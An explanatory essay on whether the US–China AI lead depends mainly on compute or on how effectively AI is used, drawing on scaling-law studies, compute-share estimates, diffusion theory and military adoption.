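# Whether compute or effective use of AI decides the lead in an AI race

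## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Several American and Chinese companies are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence, and many people call this an AI race. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead on the American side. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI are among the best-known Chinese developers. Since 2022 the United States has used export controls to limit China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. People who write about the race disagree about what keeps one side ahead.

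One position in that debate assumes that very capable AI is only a few years away. If so, two rivals would differ mainly in how much computing power each has and how well each uses AI.

A lead could come from many other sources. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, reviews the advantages people commonly credit to China: talent, electricity, data, commercial success, fast adoption, and the popularity of its open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download and run). Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, adds manufacturing, minerals, alliances, logistics and public finances. Someone who holds the claim can agree that all of these matter to a country, but argue that over a few years each will be about equal on both sides, easy for the follower to copy, or too slow to change the result, as a chip factory that opens in five years would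 be in a race that ends in three.

The claim has no single founding text. The nearest published versions are *Why America Wins*, an essay by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, and a March 2026 article by Captain Kyle Dotterrer for the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US Army's academy. *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that what matters in the near term is who can get the most use out of the models, which is close to half of the claim.

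### Compute

Compute means the AI chips that a developer or country can use, owned or rented, measured by processing capacity. Rented chips count because the largest companies rent them. According to Dwarkesh Patel's *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years*, Google reportedly pays SpaceX $900 million a month for about 110,000 of Nvidia's chips. Processing capacity is a better measure than the number of chips because one new chip can do the work of several old ones.

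Developers use compute in three ways. Experiment compute goes to testing research ideas, training compute to producing the final model, and inference compute to running the finished model for customers or the company's own staff. Experiments take the largest part of AI companies' compute spending, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), but the shares change over time. Patel estimates that inference took roughly a quarter of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and probably half or more by mid-2026. Two companies with the same number of chips can therefore have quite different amounts of compute left for building the next model.

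Chip utilisation, the share of time that chips are busy, also counts as compute, although it sounds like a form of effective use. A company whose 100,000 chips are idle half the time gets the same processing as a company with 50,000 chips that run constantly. Engineers can measure the lost processing capacity and subtract it from the total. The benefit of the processing is a separate matter and much harder to measure.

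### Lead, frontier and short timelines

The frontier is the most capable models at a given time. A lead is the number of months the follower takes to match a capability the leader already has. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, measures leads with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. By this measure, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023.

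*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, distinguishes two ways to measure a lead in months. The backward-looking gap is the time since the frontier was where the follower is today. The forward-looking gap is the time the follower will need to reach today's frontier. Published figures are usually backward-looking, because the forward-looking gap requires a forecast. But a claim about who will be ahead when very capable AI arrives depends on the forward-looking gap, and the two gaps can differ a good deal. If the leader has recently sped up its research and the follower has not, the follower may be seven months behind by the backward-looking measure and still need a year to reach today's frontier.

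Release dates also make the lead harder to measure. Epoch AI dates models by their public release, but American companies often keep their best models in-house for months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the American lead for this reason.

"Short timelines" is the view that AI able to do most expert work, including AI research, will arrive within a few years. A May 2026 Anthropic essay, for example, sets out two scenarios for the United States and China in 2028. The claim depends heavily on short timelines. Epoch AI thinks the compute gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, but it is far less certain about later years.

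### Three kinds of use

Effective use is how much useful work an organisation gets from AI systems, given the models and compute it has. Holding models and compute fixed avoids counting the benefits of extra compute twice. A company that runs twice as many copies of a model because it has twice as many chips has more compute, but it uses AI more effectively only if it gets more out of each copy.

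People who say "use" often mean different things by it:

- Research use is effective use inside AI development itself: AI systems that write code, design experiments and help to build the next model.
- Economic use is effective use across the economy, in offices, factories, hospitals and so on.
- Military use is effective use in armed forces.

The Modern War Institute article is mostly about military use, particularly how quickly an army can get an available model into the field. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* covers economic and military use together, which it calls "applications". It describes an imagined America whose GPT-7 sits in a data centre answering questions while China's GPT-6 helps to run schools, factories and drones. By the definition of a lead given above, America is still ahead in that story, though it may be the weaker country.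 So the claims that China is winning on use and that America is keeping its lead can both be true.

Of these, only research use directly affects the lead, because it changes how soon a developer's next model arrives and how good it is. Economic use affects the lead indirectly, by bringing in revenue that the developer spends on more chips. That takes time, and there is little of it if timelines are short. Military use has little effect on who builds the best model, but it greatly affects how much a lead is worth. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) makes separate arguments about compute that speeds up AI research and compute that runs AI workers in the economy and, if needed, the military.

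### The claim as an equation

The claim fits on one line:

log(lead) = log(compute ratio) + log(use ratio) + remainder

A compute ratio of 10 means the leader has ten times the follower's compute. A use ratio of 10 would mean the leader gets ten times as much useful work from each unit of compute as the follower does. The lead in this equation is also a ratio, which measures the leader's overall advantage in producing better AI and is converted to months afterwards. The remainder covers everything else, such as talent, data and luck, and the claim is that it is close to zero.

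A factor can be very important and still add nothing to either side's lead if both sides have it. Epoch AI gives the example of a trick that makes training more efficient. If both sides adopt it, a tenfold gap in compute stays tenfold.

Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the equation means that the advantages multiply. Suppose the leader has a million chips and the follower has 100,000 of the same kind. If the leader gets one unit of useful work from each chip per day, the follower must get ten to keep up. In base-10 logarithms, the leader's compute advantage contributes +1 and the follower's better use contributes −1, which sum to zero. If the follower uses AI only twice as well, it is still behind by a factor of five.

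The number of months a compute ratio corresponds to depends on how fast the frontier moves. Patel estimates that leading companies' compute grows about threefold a year, and Dotterrer gives a similar figure for algorithmic efficiency, the gains that let a developer reach the same performance with less compute. Together, these figures imply that effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms, grows about ninefold a year at the frontier. (Effective compute is different from effective use.) At that rate, a follower with a tenth of the leader's effective compute is log 10 ÷ log 9 years behind, or between twelve and thirteen months.

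Other estimates land in the same region. Astral Codex Ten equates a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years. ChinaTalk reports a calculation by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, in which a sixteenfold advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months, going by how capabilities have grown with compute in the past. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling is worth a little over three months. At that rate, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would stand as follows:

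| Follower's advantage in use | Leader's remaining overall advantage | Leader's lead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 times | about 11 months |
| 2 times | 5 times | about 8 months |
| 5 times | 2 times | about 3 months |
| 10 times | none | 0 |

The simple equation probably overstates how much extra chips speed up research. Parrack estimates that a developer with 3.5 times its rival's compute might do research only about 1.9 times as fast, because research does not divide neatly into parallel pieces. The equation also makes some gains hard to classify. A better algorithm counts under use if the developer found it because its AI systems did the research well, but under the remainder if the developer read about it in a rival's paper. An outsider who sees only the finished model usually cannot tell which happened.

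### Why the answer matters

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for the industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that safety work needed time to keep up. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators embedded in every frontier company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible.

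In a passage that Qian quotes, Amodei writes that the middle step, pacing among democracies, "will be limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes". If democracies slow down by more than that lead, Chinese projects that have not slowed down will pass them. Amodei therefore wants the lead to be as large as possible, to leave room to slow down. He also suggests that an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. That is longer than the lead itself, which is seven months on Epoch AI's index and about nine by ChinaTalk's estimate, so the lead alone would not provide all the time Amodei hopes for.

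How much of its lead a country would lose by slowing down depends on what the lead consists of. Parrack thinks America can slow down and stay ahead, because its real advantage is having about nine times China's compute, and it would keep those chips while it held back its research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Such limits would restrict the use of AI in research, so a country whose lead came from that use would give up part of it by obeying them. Export controls protect a lead in compute but do much less to protect a lead in use.

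People in Washington widely agree that the lead matters. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reported that Donald Trump attacked Amodei's proposal, but that both want to prevent China from catching up. On a trip to Washington, Qian asked people how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer.

The same question comes up between companies in one country. In April 2026, shortly after Anthropic unveiled Mythos, its most powerful model at the time, OpenAI told investors in a memo that it had the advantage in compute, with 1.9 gigawatts of capacity in 2025 against an estimated 1.4 for Anthropic, according to Mint's *Why was Claude Mythos really delayed?* (Companies often state compute as the electrical power their data centres can draw.) *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the growth of OpenAI's spending at threefold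 a year, against fourfold for Anthropic, so Anthropic has been gaining.

Companies in one country make a cleaner comparison than countries do, since they hire from the same pool of researchers, buy from the same chipmakers and operate under the same laws, but the remainder does not disappear. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) counts five companies that have been able to spend billions of dollars on a cutting-edge model, and judges that three have little to show for it. One of the three, Meta, suffered from internal dysfunction and frequent changes of leadership. Meta had the compute, and poor management of people is not obviously a failure to use AI well. Unless the poor management also kept Meta's researchers from getting much out of their AI tools, it belongs in the remainder, which is near zero according to the claim.

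## The case that compute decides the lead

People who think compute decides the lead accept that talent, data and algorithms matter, but argue that a developer cannot get much out of them without chips. In *2028* (2026), an essay on how the United States and China might stand in 2028, Anthropic calls compute the most important ingredient of frontier AI and treats the other inputs as irrelevant if compute runs short. The AI Futures Project gives compute as its one reason for expecting America to win. Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers whose chip supply it wants to restrict, so its argument needs support from evidence gathered by others.

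Compute can improve a developer's position by allowing larger training runs, more experiments that lead to better algorithms, and more copies of a finished model at work.

### Larger training runs

A developer with more chips can train a bigger model on more data. For more than a decade, models have made fewer errors as developers put more compute into training them, and the improvement has been regular enough for researchers to describe it with formulas called scaling laws. The compute used to train the most notable models has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025).

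Algorithms improved over the same years, so the growth of compute does not show by itself how much of the progress it caused. At MIT, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the two. They collected 809 language models that came out between October 2022 and March 2025, along with each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that covers many academic subjects. They calculated training compute as six times the number of parameters (the numbers a model learns) times the number of tokens (the word fragments it trains on). Then they fitted this equation:

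ln(odds of a correct answer) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

The period effect covers the gains that all developers shared over time, with the 30 months split into three periods. The developer effect is the lasting advantage of each of ten large developers over small ones, which is the "secret sauce" of the title. The model effect is what remains for each model.

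The 0.79 means that ten times the compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, which would raise a model from 50% of questions right to about 69%. With compute held equal, models from the last period had log-odds 0.69 higher than models from the first. Shared algorithmic progress therefore helped developers as much as about 7.5 times the compute would have, since 10^(0.69/0.79) ≈ 7.5.

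Over the same period, the compute behind the best model grew about 5,000-fold. The top scorer in the first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, with 30%, and the top scorer in the last was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, with 85%. Mertens and colleagues divide the improvement between the two models as follows (the parts do not add up exactly because of rounding):

| Source of the improvement | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
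| More training compute | +2.9 |
| Shared algorithmic progress | +0.7 |
| The developer's own techniques | +0.3 |
| Features of the individual model | −1.3 |
| Total | +2.5 |

Compute alone would have produced a larger gain than the one observed, but GPT-4.5 was inefficient by OpenAI's standards. Compute's share of the top model's performance rose from 77% in the first period to 88% in the last, and the study's headline figure of 80–90% comes from these shares.

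Below the frontier, compute matters much less. Across all 809 models, it accounts for 32% of the differences in score, while features of individual models account for 47%. Microsoft got as much out of its compute as a small developer would get from 60 times the amount. The equivalent multiple was 2.3 for DeepSeek and about 6 for Google, 7 for Alibaba's Qwen models and 10 for OpenAI, although the OpenAI estimate is too uncertain to tell apart from a small developer's. Even after allowing for the developer and the release period, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much from their compute as models at the 10th. Neither the US nor China has a clear advantage in efficiency on these numbers, which fits the idea that the other factors roughly cancel out.

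Developers have also become much better at reaching old levels of performance with less compute. Among the large developers, the compute needed for a score of 15% fell 50-fold during the study. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* puts the fall at about 60-fold a year, using a different test and counting only the model that reached each level with the least compute. At that rate, a follower whose training runs are a tenth the size of the leader's could match a new frontier model about seven months later, which is also the average Chinese lag on Epoch AI's index. A shortage of compute therefore delays a follower but doesn't stop it from matching the leader's earlier models.

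The MIT result is good evidence that compute drove the frontier forward, but weaker evidence that it decides the lead. The 80–90% figure describes how the best models improved over time, while a lead depends on the difference between rivals at the same time. The data allow a rough comparison between two rivals. DeepSeek V3 scored 73%, while OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which used about 60 times as much compute, scored 85%. By the equation, that much extra compute should have raised the log-odds by 1.4, but the actual difference was 0.7, about half as much.

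The data also have gaps. Leading companies rarely publish how much compute they use, so Mertens and colleagues took estimates for the large closed models from an outside website. When they left those models out, compute was still the largest source of improvement at the frontier. The sample ends in March 2025 and excludes reasoning models, which learn to work through problems at length, because the data did not capture the compute they use while reasoning. When ten such models were added, compute accounted for less of the frontier progress but was still the largest factor.

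The compute measure also misses most reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. This has become a serious omission. In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI Futures Project's scenario for 2027, Dean (2025) expected training after a model's initial run, much of it reinforcement learning, to take 60% of the leading company's training compute in 2026, up from 40% in 2024. The measure also leaves out experiments, which makes compute look less important than it is. If a developer ran thousands of tests to find an efficient method, it used compute to find that method, but the regression counts the benefit as secret sauce.

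### More experiments

Developers find better algorithms largely by trial and error, and every trial uses chips. Anthropic therefore describes algorithmic improvements as "both a function and a multiplier of compute, not a substitute for it". If a developer has five times its rival's chips, and the extra experiments lead it to algorithms twice as efficient as its rival's, it has ten times the rival's effective compute. It can use some of that for further experiments, and Anthropic expects this loop to tighten as AI models do more of the research themselves.

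The AI Futures Project imagines a company whose number of researchers grows a thousandfold, each as good as the best in the field, while its compute stays the same. In its model, progress speeds up only 25-fold because the researchers have to wait for chips to run their experiments. The project argues that China would therefore gain very little from having two to four times America's talent. Other researchers dispute the model's assumptions, and the 25-fold figure depends on how well AI labour can replace compute in research.

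Company budgets offer some support for the view that compute decides the lead. The AI Futures Project reports that OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on labour, and *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives a ratio of nearly ten to one for compute to salaries. But part of that compute serves customers rather than research, and spending on compute may be high because chips are expensive. The budgets show that OpenAI needs a great deal of compute, but they don't show how much faster its research would go with twice as much.

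Dean also forecasts, as a best guess, that the leading company will use 35% of its compute for experiments by the end of 2027, up from 4% in 2024, and only about 6% to run AI researchers. Running more AI researchers would take chips away from the experiments they need to learn anything.

Developers with more compute may also get more out of widely known ideas. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a handful of changes that work better in larger training runs. If so, a published trick helps a company with a huge cluster more than one with a small cluster, and the leader's advantage grows even though both know the trick. The article also suggests that better data may explain most software progress, which would support the compute case less, since developers can improve their data partly by selecting it carefully.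 But improving data also takes compute, because developers increasingly use models to write training data. Dean expects this to take about a fifth of the leading company's compute.

### More copies at work

Lennart Heim, who led compute research at the think tank RAND, puts more weight on what happens after training. In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), Heim compares AI systems to remote colleagues. Each copy of a model needs chips for as long as it works, so the number of AI workers a country can employ depends on its compute. Heim estimates that America has about ten times China's compute and can therefore field about ten times as many AI workers, in drug discovery, logistics, robotics and AI research itself. (The commentary also gives the two countries' shares of world compute as 77% and 12%, which implies a ratio nearer six.)

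Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* converts OpenAI's computing power into an equivalent number of human workers. In 2025 OpenAI ran its models on chips equivalent to about 480,000 of Nvidia's H100s. From that figure and the number of messages ChatGPT sends, Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. A person thinking for eight hours gets through about 240,000 tokens, so GPT-5's output would match that of about 80 million people. But GPT-5 often uses far more tokens than a person to do the same job, typically between 100,000 and a million on software tasks that take a person an hour. At that rate, OpenAI could run between 2.4 million and 24 million digital workers.

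Epoch AI's combined estimate is about 7 million, with a range from 400,000 to around 300 million. So wide a range makes the number nearly useless, but the calculation shows what Heim means. All else equal, twice the chips means twice the workers. The calculation also shows the argument's limits, because the tokens needed for an hour's work vary tenfold. An organisation that does each job with a tenth of the tokens gains as much as one that buys ten times the chips.

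The total work an organisation gets from AI can be modelled as the number of copies it runs multiplied by how much each copy accomplishes. Compute limits the number of copies, and effective use determines what each one accomplishes. A company may know how to direct 10,000 AI agents, but that skill helps little if its chips can run only 500. A country short of chips therefore cannot make up the whole difference by using AI more effectively.

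Limited compute already affects paying customers. In late March 2026, some heavy users of Anthropic's Claude ran through a five-hour allowance in 20 minutes, and the company told subscribers that sessions would use up their limits faster at busy times. In an interview for Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, Heim explained that if ten times as many people use AI ten times as heavily, the provider needs close to 100 times the compute. Heim added that people waste a lot of compute by giving trivial questions to the most powerful models, and that ChatGPT now sends many questions to models that need less. Using AI more effectively in this way frees chips for other work.

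Heim is less confident that compute determines who has the best single model. He compares compute to factory equipment. A firm with few production lines can still build one flagship product, but it cannot make many or try many designs. Even American companies spend only a fraction of their compute on training frontier models, so China can concentrate enough chips on one project to compete. In the spring of 2025 Heim expected Chinese models to match American ones within the year. By Epoch AI's index they did not, because the gap has been at least four months ever since 2023. Either the shortage of compute hurt Chinese models more than Heim expected, or something besides compute held them back.

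Most of the AI workers in Heim's argument would work in the wider economy. The number doing AI research, which directly affects the lead, depends on how much compute a single developer has.

### One project or a whole country

A country's total compute is a poor guide to the compute behind its best model, because many companies share the total. The AI Futures Project starts from an estimate that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15%. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* reports the same shares. But OpenAI had 5–10% of the world total, and DeepSeek had barely 1%.

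The AI Futures Project then imagines that China, which has 15% of world compute, combines most of its chips in one national project with 10% of the world total. American companies stay separate, and the largest grows to 15–20%. China closes most of the gap between the leading projects by pooling chips it already has. The leading American project has only 1.5 to 2 times the compute of the Chinese one, even though America as a whole still has five times as much as China.

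At the Institute for Progress's rate of a little over three months of lead per doubling of compute, a compute ratio of five gives a lead of seven or eight months, while a ratio of 1.5 to 2 gives only two or three. The AI Futures Project forecasts that China will stay three to six months behind through 2028, somewhat more than a project compute ratio of 1.5 to 2 alone would give.

The result depends on which countries concentrate their compute and how much each starts with. The first three rows of the table use the AI Futures Project's national shares.

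| Assumption | Chinese project's share of world compute | US project's share | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither country concentrates (2024, DeepSeek and OpenAI) | 1% | 5–10% | 5–10 |
| Only China concentrates, putting in two thirds of its compute | 10% | 15–20% | 1.5–2 |
| Both countries put in two thirds | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| China has 5% of world compute and puts in two thirds; OpenAI has 10–15% | about 3% | 10–15% | 3–4.5 |

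The last row uses more recent figures. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of world compute at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts OpenAI's share at 10–15% on the same date. OpenAI's compute has quadrupled each year while the world total has tripled, so the AI Futures Project's figure of 15–20% for the leading company looks reasonable.

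China has not yet concentrated its compute as the AI Futures Project imagined. The scenario had the process starting in 2026, but in December of that year 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* described an industry divided between giants such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance and a handful of startups. Putting 10% of world compute into one project would also leave China with 5% for everything else, compared with 55–60% in the United States. China would come close to the United States in training and experiments, but outside the main project it would have about a twelfth of the American capacity to run AI workers.

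Even one company's total can overstate the compute it has for frontier models. Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, but according to Epoch AI about half of that goes to its cloud business, and some of the rest runs services such as content recommendation. Google DeepMind, the division that builds Google's frontier models, may have had no more compute than OpenAI at the end of 2025.

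### Whether scarcity breeds efficiency

Some people think a shortage of chips could help China in the long run. After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, John Villasenor wrote for the Brookings Institution that "scarcity fosters innovation," in a passage that IAPS quotes. He argued that export controls had pushed Chinese companies to develop very efficient training methods, and that China would eventually make its own advanced chips as well. DeepSeek V3, released a few weeks before R1, matched the performance of OpenAI's GPT-4 from 2023 at about a tenth of the training cost.

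Supporters of the compute case reply that a more efficient method multiplies the compute of everyone who adopts it, so the ratio between leader and follower stays the same. IAPS adds that companies use such savings to train larger models and serve more customers, so demand for compute keeps rising. It also argues that if scarcity were an advantage, countries would put tariffs on AI chips to gain it and AI companies would sell off their chips, but none do.

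This reply works only if the leader learns the method. Leaders have had little trouble learning DeepSeek's methods, since most Chinese companies release their best models for anyone to download. But the MIT study found lasting differences in efficiency between developers, so some methods evidently do not spread. If a follower found a method that made its compute five times as effective and kept it secret, it could make up for having a fifth of the leader's chips.

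There is little evidence that scarcity has produced such a method. In the MIT study, DeepSeek had the smallest advantage over small developers of any of the ten large developers, although the sample excludes R1. DeepSeek also had more compute than its reputation suggests. The AI Futures Project notes that early reports put its training budget at $6 million, but a later estimate put the real cost at about $1.6 billion. It also notes that DeepSeek bought many of its chips just before the export controls took effect.

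### How large a lead compute could buy

According to 80,000 Hours, America had about 16 times China's compute in December 2026 and led by six and a half months. That lead is half of what the Institute for Progress's calculation gives for that ratio. One explanation, based on the AI Futures Project's arithmetic, is that American companies divide the country's compute between them. Anthropic's explanation is that Chinese developers smuggle in chips, rent American chips in data centres abroad, and train their models on the outputs of American models.

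In the first of Anthropic's two scenarios, the American government closes these channels, and by 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones. In the second, the government does nothing, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Anthropic also cites an estimate that tighter restrictions would give America about 11 times the compute of China's AI sector.

At the Institute for Progress's rate, a compute ratio of 11 gives a lead of about 11 months, close to the low end of Anthropic's range. The high end, 24 months, would require a ratio of more than 150 at that rate. It therefore also depends on either China losing a large benefit from copying American models or the research loop compounding much faster than it has in the past. If the loop does not speed up, compute can plausibly deliver a lead of about a year.

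Anthropic ranks model intelligence first among the fronts of the contest, but does not think a lead there would settle it. The other fronts it names are domestic adoption, worldwide distribution of AI products and political stability. It warns that if China put slightly weaker models to work across its economy and security services faster than America did, the gains could outweigh America's lead in intelligence.

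## The case that putting AI to use decides the lead

Anthropic's warning about China draws on an old idea, that a country gains power from a technology by using it widely rather than by having the best version first. People who hold this view think a gap of a few months between countries' best models matters little compared with how quickly each country gets AI into its factories, offices and armed forces. Few of them think wide use by itself produces better models.

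In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, the security analysts Kahl and Mitre count at least five races between the United States and China. They separate the race to innovate from the races to adopt AI in the economy and in national security organisations, and argue that a country can reach the frontier first and still lose the other races.

### Spreading a technology through an economy

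In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that a country rises by adopting a general-purpose technology across its whole economy sooner than its rivals do, even if someone else invented it. General-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the computer, keep improving, have uses in most industries and combine well with other inventions. Many scholars have held instead that a country rises by dominating the newest and fastest-growing industries. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, he explains that a technology has little effect until people take it up.

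In the late nineteenth century Germany had outstanding chemists and a dominant chemical industry, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy. Ding credits the spread of machine tools, the powered machines that cut and shape metal. American manufacturers in many industries used them to make interchangeable parts, which raised productivity across the economy, something a lead in chemicals alone could not do. Manufacturers needed people who could run and adapt the machines, so Ding gives most weight to "skill infrastructure", the schools and training systems that widen the supply of engineers. Examples are evening lectures for mechanics in the first industrial revolution and computer science degrees in the computer age.

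Ding thinks the United States has better prospects with AI than China because it is ahead in software engineering skills and in companies' use of information technology. The view that use decides the contest therefore does not imply that China is winning.

The theory's weak point, for anyone who expects very capable AI within a few years, is the long delay Ding's book describes between the arrival of a general-purpose technology and the gains in productivity. In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of reviews with a reply from Ding, Daniel Drezner points out that, if Ding is right, the process behind a change of economic leadership starts decades before the change itself. Computers were common in American offices years before the productivity boom of the 1990s. If AI spreads at that speed, the country that uses it best will see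 the benefit long after the race to very capable AI is over.

AI might speed up its own adoption. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask in their review whether AI differs from earlier technologies because it replaces workers at an accelerating rate, so that its ability to copy itself drives its spread. AI systems that can rewrite a company's software, train its staff and redesign its procedures could cut the delay before widespread adoption from decades to years. Ding's theory would then fit short timelines, but a country's adoption would depend less on its schools and engineers and more on how many capable AI workers it could run. That number depends on compute, so much of the advantage would return to the side with more chips.

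### Getting a model into the field

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, asked in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) why armed forces that know about the same invention get different results from it. In Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, the result depends on how much the invention costs and how much an organisation has to change to use it. Horowitz uses the term "organisational capital" for the ability to change. Armed forces have more of it if they spend money on experiments, define their purpose broadly and have not had decades to become set in their habits.

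Britain's navy built the first aircraft carriers, around the end of the First World War, but mostly used them to support its battleships. The American and Japanese navies made the carrier the main striking force of the fleet, and by 1942 they were fighting battles in which the opposing ships never came within sight of each other. Most other navies did not adopt carriers, because they were very expensive and required new training, new career paths for pilots and new ways of fighting.

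An army that wants to use AI does not have to pay to train a model, since it can buy one or download one for free. The difficult part is changing how the army works, so by Horowitz's theory organisational capital should decide which armies succeed. A large, old and successful military is not obviously good at that kind of change. In *Engines of Power* (2021), Ding and Allan Dafoe use the history of electricity to argue that general-purpose technologies change warfare broadly but late, and mostly benefit armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry.

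Captain Dotterrer, in an article for the Modern War Institute, goes further and argues that speed is the deciding factor. The physics of fission has been in textbooks for most of a century, but only nine countries have built a nuclear bomb, because enriched uranium is scarce and governments can block the supply. Dotterrer considers AI harder to hold back because developers publish their methods, many release the models themselves, and chips are on sale around the world. By Dotterrer's figures, open-weight models trail the best models by three months, and within a year people can run the same capabilities on consumer hardware. When Meta's LLaMA model leaked in March 2023, outside programmers produced improved variants within weeks.

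Dotterrer concludes that neither side can keep a breakthrough to itself, and that the country that fields new capabilities fastest will win. He still counts compute among the things that determine how fast a country can do this. A military needs chips to adapt a model to its own purposes, and it needs some of them aboard ships and aircraft, where the connection to a data centre may fail.

A country that trails in AI models can still field them first if its army brings them into service faster and the time saved is longer than the other country's lead. Suppose an American company releases a model and a Chinese company matches it seven months later. If the American army needs 24 months to bring such a model into service and the Chinese army needs 12, Chinese soldiers have it in month 19, five months before American soldiers do.

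If both armies needed only one month to field the model, American soldiers would have it in month 1 and Chinese soldiers in month 8, and the United States would keep its full seven-month lead. Fielding speed therefore matters most when armies are slow, as they are now. According to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, armed forces need years rather than months to turn AI into an advantage on the battlefield.

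The Pentagon has adopted much of this reasoning. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy that directs the armed forces to integrate commercial models within 30 days of their public release. It also sets up a board to remove obstacles, requires each service to plan how it will develop AI talent, and instructs officials to treat cycle time and adoption rates "as decisive variables in the AI era". FPRI's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs. China's Diffusion Model* (2026) interprets the plan as a race to turn promising experiments into equipment that troops trust and use. If the armed forces met the 30-day target, American models would reach the field with almost all of their lead intact.

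Meeting it will be hard, for reasons that Horowitz's theory would predict. Dotterrer went through an Army programme that trains officers in machine learning and sends them back to their units. Its graduates have a worse promotion record than the Army as a whole, because the programme takes up four years when officers are expected to complete the assignments that lead to promotion. In December 2025 the Army created a separate career track for AI specialists, which may help. Engineers outside the Army who could do the same work can earn six- or seven-figure salaries at technology companies.

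A 30-day target measures speed, and an army can adopt a bad system quickly. American intelligence agencies noted in their March 2026 threat assessment that AI had already influenced the choice of targets in recent conflicts. A system that picks the wrong targets does more damage if an army adopts it sooner and relies on it more, yet its cycle time and adoption rate would look excellent. Dotterrer treats each week of testing as a week in which the same capability spreads to adversaries. But testing also shows an army whether a model works on the army's own data, and an army that rushes may discover the errors in combat.

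FPRI thinks people misunderstand China's military AI progress when they treat it as a contest in technology rather than adoption. China's armed forces have moved from mechanisation to information systems and now to what their writers call "intelligentization", which includes faster decisions and attacks. China's policy of fusing civilian and military technology should help adoption, because the military can procure a commercial technique and then spread its use through follow-on contracts.

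The documented uses of commercial models are more modest. China's military has been using DeepSeek to modernise its healthcare systems, according to an analysis by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies that The Cipher Brief cites. Software for military hospitals is real adoption, but it is weak evidence of whether China would be faster at putting AI into command or targeting. Carlos Perez, a security specialist interviewed by The Cipher Brief, notes that China also runs models it has not released, so its true position could be better or worse than public comparisons suggest. The belief that China fields AI faster rests mostly on how its institutions are supposed to work, and few measured examples support it.

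### Whether China uses AI more

There is much more to measure in the economy. In August 2025, China's government published its AI Plus plan to bring AI into manufacturing, health care, education, scientific research and government services. According to Minval Politika's *Гонка ИИ выходит из-под контроля*, a Russian-language summary of a Foreign Policy article, the plan calls for AI agents and smart devices to reach 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030, but it is unclear what the percentages measure.

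Many observers credit China with the lead in using AI. Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister, said in October 2026 that China was many steps ahead in applying AI to the real economy. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* attributes China's advantage to decades of experience automating factories and digitising infrastructure. Analysts at JPMorganChase say America is betting on frontier capability, and China on adoption, scale and AI in physical systems.

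Industrial robots are the strongest evidence that China leads in putting AI to use. Wilkins, in *China Is Starting to Pull Ahead of US in AI Race*, cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which found that China installs industrial robots at nearly nine times the American rate. According to The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, China accounted for 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. But China also has far more factories and factory jobs to automate, and many industrial robots repeat a fixed movement with little or no AI. The figures show that China is very good at automating factories, but not whether that will carry over to language models and AI agents, which mostly work in software.

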